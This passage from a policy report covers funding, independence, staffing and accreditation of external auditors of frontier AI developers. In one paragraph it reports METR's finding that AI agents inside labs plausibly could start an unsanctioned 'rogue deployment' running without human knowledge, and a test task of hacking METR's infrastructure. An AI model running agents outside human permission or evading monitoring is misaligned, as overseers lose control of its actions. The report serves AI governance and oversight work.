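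Meta and TikTok paid the fee while challenging it in court. On 10 September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The fee depends on a service's average number of monthly users, and the Commission had set out its counting method in annexes to the decisions it sent to each company. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Court ruled that such an essential part of the calculation should have been set out in a delegated act, as the audit rules were.

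The Court found no error affecting the companies' duty to pay. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to redo the paperwork. A Commission spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the ruling required "a purely formal correction". The Commission still appealed both judgments, and the appeals were pending at the end of March 2026.

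By then, there were eleven court cases about the fees, six of them about the 2025 fees. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that companies object to how the Commission counts users and to its use of profits from the whole corporate group. A levy for AI audits would probably face similar challenges. Lawmakers could avoid the problem in the 2025 judgments by putting the whole formula in the law or a delegated act. A broader challenge to the cost of regulation seems less likely to succeed. Amazon argued that the DSA's special rules for very large platforms are disproportionate, partly because of their cost. The General Court rejected that argument, though Amazon has appealed (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

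Copying the DSA's fee formula for AI would be a mistake. The fee is capped at 0.05% of a provider's worldwide annual net income (Digital Policy Alert, *Delegated regulation on methodology for calculating the supervisory fee enters into force*), so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. An AI developer could spend billions on training dangerous models, make a loss and leave its profitable rivals to pay for its audit. Training compute would be a better basis, since the AI Act already uses it to identify the most capable models.

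Money also doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. In 2025, the Commission spent €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had expected to need for the tasks the fee covers. About half of the difference was in staff costs, because the Commission recruited later than planned. An AI regulator could likewise collect enough money for thorough audits before finding anyone to carry out or supervise them.

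### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For leading companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be about $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to what large US companies pay for their financial audits. Even the smallest contribution in this range would cover more than a dozen audits at Brundage and colleagues' lowest assurance level.

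The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial funding. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from both industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for evaluators, approve methods, and move evaluators to a different company after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

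A voluntary fund could start without legislation, and no single company could dismiss its evaluator. But the companies that finance the fund might still control it together. Suppose five companies are each worth €3 million in future profit to an evaluator, so the fund is worth €15 million. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the fund's work by 6 percentage points, the evaluator's expected loss would be €900,000, the same as in the original example. Pooling the money therefore removes the pressure only if the companies have no say over who gets work. A nonprofit board with a majority from outside the industry would help, but companies could still threaten to stop contributing. A legal duty to contribute would remove that threat and prevent companies from staying out to save money.

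Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the contributions. It avoids the DSA fee's problem with loss-making companies, but a developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company may have little capital spending of its own. Companies that use the same data centres for AI and other services would also have some freedom to decide how much of their spending counts as AI.

Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers and insure them. Insuring the boilers gave the association a strong reason to inspect them carefully, because it would have to pay if one it had passed blew up. The AI fund would not bear the cost of an AI disaster. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually offer lower premiums to companies with credible evaluations,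 but they acknowledge that AI risks are hard to insure because they could be global.

### Paying for quality

Even a payment that doesn't depend on the result can reward quantity over quality. The DSA lets users take disputes over removed posts and closed accounts to eleven certified bodies outside the courts. The platform bears the costs whether it wins or loses, so the bodies should have no financial reason to favour it. But in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue that the fee structure now encourages these bodies to handle many cases rather than to handle them well. They call for empirical study of this. An audit fund that paid a fixed price per report could similarly attract firms that write reports quickly.

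Gujarat's solution was to repeat some of the work and pay for accuracy, and a regulator or fund could do the same. A typical platform has about 69 duties in scope, so rechecking a random fifth would mean repeating the tests for about 14. For an AI model, a second team could rerun a fifth of the evaluator's tests. An evaluator who falsified ten results would have an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. The company would have to keep an exact copy of the tested version, along with its tools and safeguards.

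Because an AI model's answers vary, a single mismatch would prove little. Pollution also varies from day to day, so the Gujarat researchers scored each auditor on the average gap across nine measures of air and water pollution. Over many tests, an honest evaluator's errors should mostly cancel out, but the errors of one who wants to please the company would tend to make the model look safer than it is.

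## Who could credibly audit frontier models

A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a levy, but it would still have to find people qualified to audit frontier models. The firms that audit platforms can send large teams and pay damages for their mistakes, but few of their staff can test a frontier model. Specialists who can are scarce, and no outside body can punish them for a bad report.

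The table rates five types of candidate on technical skill, independence from the company, ability to protect its secrets, capacity, and accountability (whether anyone can penalise them for errors). The ratings are rough because organisations of the same type differ a lot. The table omits government institutes because they answer to ministers rather than clients.

| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Secrets | Capacity | Answerability |
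|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and consulting firms | Good on records, poor on models | Fair | Good | Good, but few AI specialists | Good |
| Specialist non-profits | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Commercial AI safety and security firms | Good in their own field | Poor | Fair | Fair, and can grow | Fair |
| Certification bodies | Good on fixed standards, poor on models | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
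| Mixed teams | Good | Depends on the lead | Fair | Fair | Good if one firm signs |

### Accounting and consulting firms

EY, Deloitte and KPMG each employ hundreds of thousands of people worldwide, and they carried out 17 of the 19 first-round platform audits. They routinely handle confidential accounts and know how to trace a decision through a company's records. They are weaker at testing the technology. EY gave no assurance on YouTube's algorithms, and even FTI, the toughest of the platform auditors, lacked the resources for its planned tests of X.

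Consulting firms are closer to the technology. Accenture has an AI business, Faculty, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI told Axios that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

A large firm could lose an AI developer as an audit client without losing much of its income. But it may have other business with that developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

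Their record in financial auditing includes major failures. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company audited by EY. In 2025 the UK's audit regulator fined BDO, the firm that replaced FTI as X's auditor. The fine is evidence against BDO's work, but it also shows that a regulator can punish a financial auditor. No regulator has comparable power over METR or SecureBio.

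### Specialist non-profits

METR has the strongest public record of assessing whether developers could lose control of their models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) gives the findings of an early-2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. No platform auditor has published anything as specific about a recommender system.

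SecureBio has similar standing in biology. SecureBio (2026) announced that the AI Office had chosen it to develop tests for biological threats, after an award from the US government's testing center.

METR and SecureBio are both small. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and Gyges puts METR's total staff at about 35. The job site Simplify lists SecureBio at 11 to 50 employees.

They also have different funding rules. METR gets most of its money from foundations and individual donors, plus a small contract with the AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier companies' employees, but accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. METR can hardly test a model without using it, so tokens for an assessment are better seen as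 access than as income. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and the objection is fair for that use. A rule could allow free tokens for assessments and make evaluators pay for those they use in their own work.

SecureBio lets companies pay for evaluations, and OpenAI covered its costs for testing GPT-5.5. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation also gave SecureBio $17.2 million for a separate division that works to detect biological threats early. While that grant was pending, SecureBio's AI team published an evaluation that found GPT-5.5's safeguards illusory on some benchmarks. Its willingness to publish that finding is encouraging, but this is only one case, and a grant of that size could still influence a small organisation.

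METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I report, a common security assessment that covers only whether controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report would test whether they worked over a period. Attackers who stole a METR key in 2026 apparently reached nothing sensitive, but a company protecting its model weights would want more evidence that METR's controls work.

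The non-profits' main weakness is that they are hard to hold accountable for their mistakes. A bad report would damage METR's reputation and perhaps reduce its donations, but METR probably has too little money to compensate anyone who relied on its findings.

### Commercial AI safety and security firms

Security companies have decades of experience in penetration testing, in which a client pays them to break into its systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this approach for AI audits because testers look for unexpected weaknesses instead of working through a list. Newer firms, such as Goodfire, specialise in AI.

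Commercial firms can probably expand faster than charities because they can raise money from investors and offer shares to staff. They can also accept liability for certain errors in their contracts, although a young company may have few assets to pay with.

They do poorly on independence because the companies they would audit are often their best customers. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, for example, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Ownership can also compromise their independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, for requiring evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor without expressly barring a competitor from controlling them. Under such a rule, an AI developer could own the firm that audits its rival, as long as the firm disclosed this.

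### Certification bodies

Germany's TÜV organisations and the American company UL Solutions test products against published standards. They are used to handling trade secrets, and an accreditation body can withdraw their right to certify. Underwriters Laboratories, from which UL Solutions grew, showed that manufacturers will pay for certification voluntarily if customers avoid products without it.

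Certification bodies need a good standard to audit against. A boiler inspector can compare a pressure reading with a limit, but Brundage and colleagues find no accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough for an audit. Certification bodies could check information security now, since its standards are mature, and take on other subjects as standards develop.

They can also approve a good procedure without noticing that the product is dangerous. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and staff hid the silicone before inspectors arrived. French appeal courts found the certifier negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light. An AI developer could similarly tidy up its logs or turn a disabled safeguard back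 on before an announced inspection.

### Mixed teams

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician Krywko interviewed, says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. If a company has specialists in training data and the auditor has none, nobody can audit that work. Few organisations could cover every role at a frontier developer, so most audits would need several organisations.

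SecureBio's work for the AI Office already follows this pattern. SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by FAR.AI, that monitors whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats more accessible. The consortium also includes SaferAI and GovAI. In a full audit, an accounting firm might trace release decisions through the company's records, while METR tests the company's monitoring and SecureBio tests the model's knowledge of biology.

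When several organisations carry out an audit, each can blame another for a mistake. Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. They also suggest that the lead sign the findings personally, a practice that has improved financial audits. A lead could still leave all the work to a subcontractor, but the signature would at least make the lead answerable for it.

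Choosing a lead auditor is difficult because an accounting firm can pay damages but might soften findings it doesn't fully understand, while a specialist would understand the findings but couldn't pay damages. On balance, the specialist seems the better lead for judging whether a model is dangerous, and the accounting firm for checking whether a company kept its promises. Audits under the Illinois law check only whether a company kept its promises, so accounting firms will probably lead many of the first audits there.

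Involving more organisations also gives more people access to secrets. The lead organisation can limit this by giving each subcontractor only the information it needs, but somebody has to see enough to notice when two harmless-looking findings add up to a serious problem.

### The dispute over evaluators' affiliations

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of its donors regard AI as a major danger, and they have funded much of the field that evaluators come from. For example, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. It gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

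These links became a political issue in September 2026, when AI companies began promising to admit outside evaluators. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that some White House officials and AI executives considered the established safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out METR. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR.

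METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to evaluate its models. Barnes, who founded METR, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research, so it has to compete with AI companies for staff.

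Critics complain either that evaluators are too friendly with the companies and will go easy on them, or that they belong to a movement that exaggerates the danger and will be too harsh. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, makes the second complaint. It compares AI safety experts to what it calls the "censorship industry" in social media, and objects to the METR chief executive's views on open borders. Those views have no obvious bearing on whether METR measured a model correctly.

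The first complaint has more substance. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but acknowledges having no proof.

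Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees the same pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Wealthy donors invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the members, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then ran an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder in the same network. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust such an arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. METR's own policy sets a similar test of whether full disclosure would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less.

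METR's published work, including its criticisms of two Anthropic risk reports, gives little sign that METR is lenient with companies, but readers can't see any criticisms it may have left out.

Clearer conflict-of-interest rules would help more than arguments about who belongs to which movement. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard is lenient about family and friends. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Most of these gaps would be easy to close by rewording the standard, but a strict rule could exclude many of the best people, since many AI experts own shares in private companies and can't sell them quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let others take part if they disclose theirs. A recent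 employee could do a narrow technical job without leading the audit.

Close contact during the work can also create ties. Chiodo worries about embedded auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays and come to see the employees as friends. Rotating individual evaluators would limit this, but only if there are enough of them.

### How many auditors the market needs

The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 providers. Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates give a rough idea of how many people it would take to audit that many companies every year. The table assumes that an audit costs $450,000 at the first assurance level, $1 million at the second and $5 million at the third, that the whole cost is staff time, and that one skilled evaluator costs $300,000 a year including overheads.

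| Assurance level | 5 developers | 10 developers | 15 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 8 people | 15 people | 23 people |
| AAL-2 | 17 people | 33 people | 50 people |
| AAL-3 | 83 people | 167 people | 250 people |

Testing individual models before release would take additional people. The earlier estimates were about seven teams if 20 riskier models came out each year and about 35 teams if 100 models all needed testing, which is 28 or 140 people at four to a team. Auditing ten developers at the second level and testing 20 models would take about 60 people, while auditing 15 developers at the third level and testing 100 models would take about 390. Both totals are probably a little high because some of the work would overlap.

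The supply of auditors is harder to count. The best guide here is the 19 organisations whose experts joined the European Commission AI Office's workshop on evaluators in July 2026. If each could spare six people, the field would have 114, or about 28 teams of four. More than 70 organisations attended the Office's workshop on model evaluation in December 2024, according to Commission figures, but these included businesses and public bodies that would never audit a frontier developer.

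On these numbers, the field could handle the smaller programme now but not the larger one. Even the smaller programme might run short of particular skills, because a team that tests hacking can't replace one that tests biology. Between March and June, METR, a leading organisation, published its assessment of four companies, a pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and several reviews of companies' own risk assessments. That is impressive for about 35 people, but the four-company assessment covered mainly the risk of losing control of AI agents.

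Independence rules further reduce the supply of auditors. Financial regulators and professional bodies often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist that earned equal fees from frontier developers and had no other income would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. If there were 15 developers with one auditor each, the market could support only two such firms, or one under a 10% limit.

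Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit. Specialists could also find other income, as METR does from donors, or subcontract to larger firms. Brundage and colleagues also recommend training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. A strict limit without such help would leave the market to the large accounting firms.

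### The AI Office's criteria for evaluators

Under the Code of Practice, a provider can skip external evaluation if it can't find a qualified independent evaluator, so the definition of "qualified" affects how often outsiders test a model. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk and the skills to test for it, and the provider should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them.

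The European Commission invited applications in June 2026 for a workshop on the proposal. It looked for applicants with experience of high-quality evaluations or a strong record of writing about how to govern them. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the workshop on 15 July.

According to the European Commission's report on the workshop, published on 21 October, attendees broadly welcomed the proposal but wanted the scoring system to be clearer and suggested changes to how it measures financial and management independence. The Office answered these points at the workshop and in the report, but presents its answers as current views that may change.

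The argument over financial independence is unsurprising, because a strict score could disqualify much of the field. The Office would have to decide whether free tokens count as income, and how to treat a grant from a company's charitable foundation to another part of the evaluator's organisation. The criteria for selecting attendees favoured organisations that evaluate models. These organisations know the work best, but many of those attending probably had an interest in the result, because the Office might later judge them by the rules they were commenting on.

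How the Office combines the scores will matter as much as the criteria. Suppose a specialist gets nine out of ten for skill and four for independence, while an accounting firm gets four and nine. If the Office adds the scores, they tie at 13. If it requires at least six on each, both fail. Only a team that combines the specialist's skill with the firm's independence could pass, and the Office would need a rule for scoring teams. Minimum scores make more sense than a total, because extra skill doesn't make a biased report more reliable.

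The criteria cover evaluators that providers hire under the Code, but not the scientific panel or the experts the European Commission appoints for its own evaluations. In its call for the January 2027 workshop, the Commission asks whether embedded evaluators should have public qualification tiers and how to credit work done under confidentiality agreements. If that work earns no credit, an evaluator with years of confidential work might score lower than a less experienced one that publishes everything.

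Evaluators will also need common methods. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has issued step-by-step best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators, starting with the purpose of an evaluation. An accreditation scheme could base its exams or inspections on guidance like this.

### Accreditation and inspection

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers. At the basic level, auditors would show that they understand AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics. They could then earn endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment. An organisation could gain accreditation if it had enough qualified staff and good quality controls. People without accreditation, such as a biologist who had never studied auditing, could still do limited technical work.

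Accreditation shows that an auditor can do good work, but somebody also has to check whether it did. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron, does this for the auditors of publicly traded companies. It sets auditing standards, inspects audits and can punish firms for bad ones.

A similar body for AI would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. It could pay more than the civil service, which would help it compete for staff. Brundage and colleagues want several governments to appoint its board members, many of them from outside the AI and auditing industries, to prevent any one group from controlling it. Some contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which the new body would oversee but which would also gain from a larger market for audits.

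A contract between a developer and its auditor can set out access, fees and publication rights. It is much less use against a lenient audit, because the company is happy with the result and has no reason to complain. An oversight body could do several things that the contract can't:

- It could open the auditor's files and have a second team repeat some of the work, even when both the company and the auditor are satisfied.
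- It could compare audits of different companies and notice if one firm never finds anything wrong.
- It could bar a bad auditor from the whole market, whereas a client can only end its own contract.
- It could read the full report and judge whether the company's redactions hide something important.

These powers would change the auditor's incentives. In the earlier example, inspections that raised the chance of exposing a false pass from 5% to just over 9% would make an honest report cheaper for the auditor than a false pass, even if the company still chose and paid the auditor.

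Brundage and colleagues note that even with the PCAOB, financial auditing has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest and too much attention to procedure. A similar body for AI would need inspectors with the same scarce skills as the auditors. If only two firms could audit frontier developers, it might hesitate to ban one, since half the industry would lose its auditor. It would therefore also need milder penalties, such as fines or a ban on an individual lead auditor.

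The threat of lawsuits can make auditors more careful, but it can also drive them away. Most specialists are far smaller than the companies they examine. A single claim could bankrupt them, whether it concerned a catastrophe or came from a company whose share price fell after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice. The oversight body's standards could define that practice, so a careless auditor would lose the protection. The FRONTIER Act's legal protection would cover careless verifiers too.

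Creating such a body would require legislation, probably in several countries. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reviews of audit quality. Reviewers could check whether a report explains its methods well enough for someone else to repeat them, and whether two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, but they would have no right to see an auditor's files. In the EU, the AI Office's scores could put some pressure on evaluators, because a provider would find it harder to defend relying on one with a low score. But the Office can fine model providers, not the evaluators they hire.
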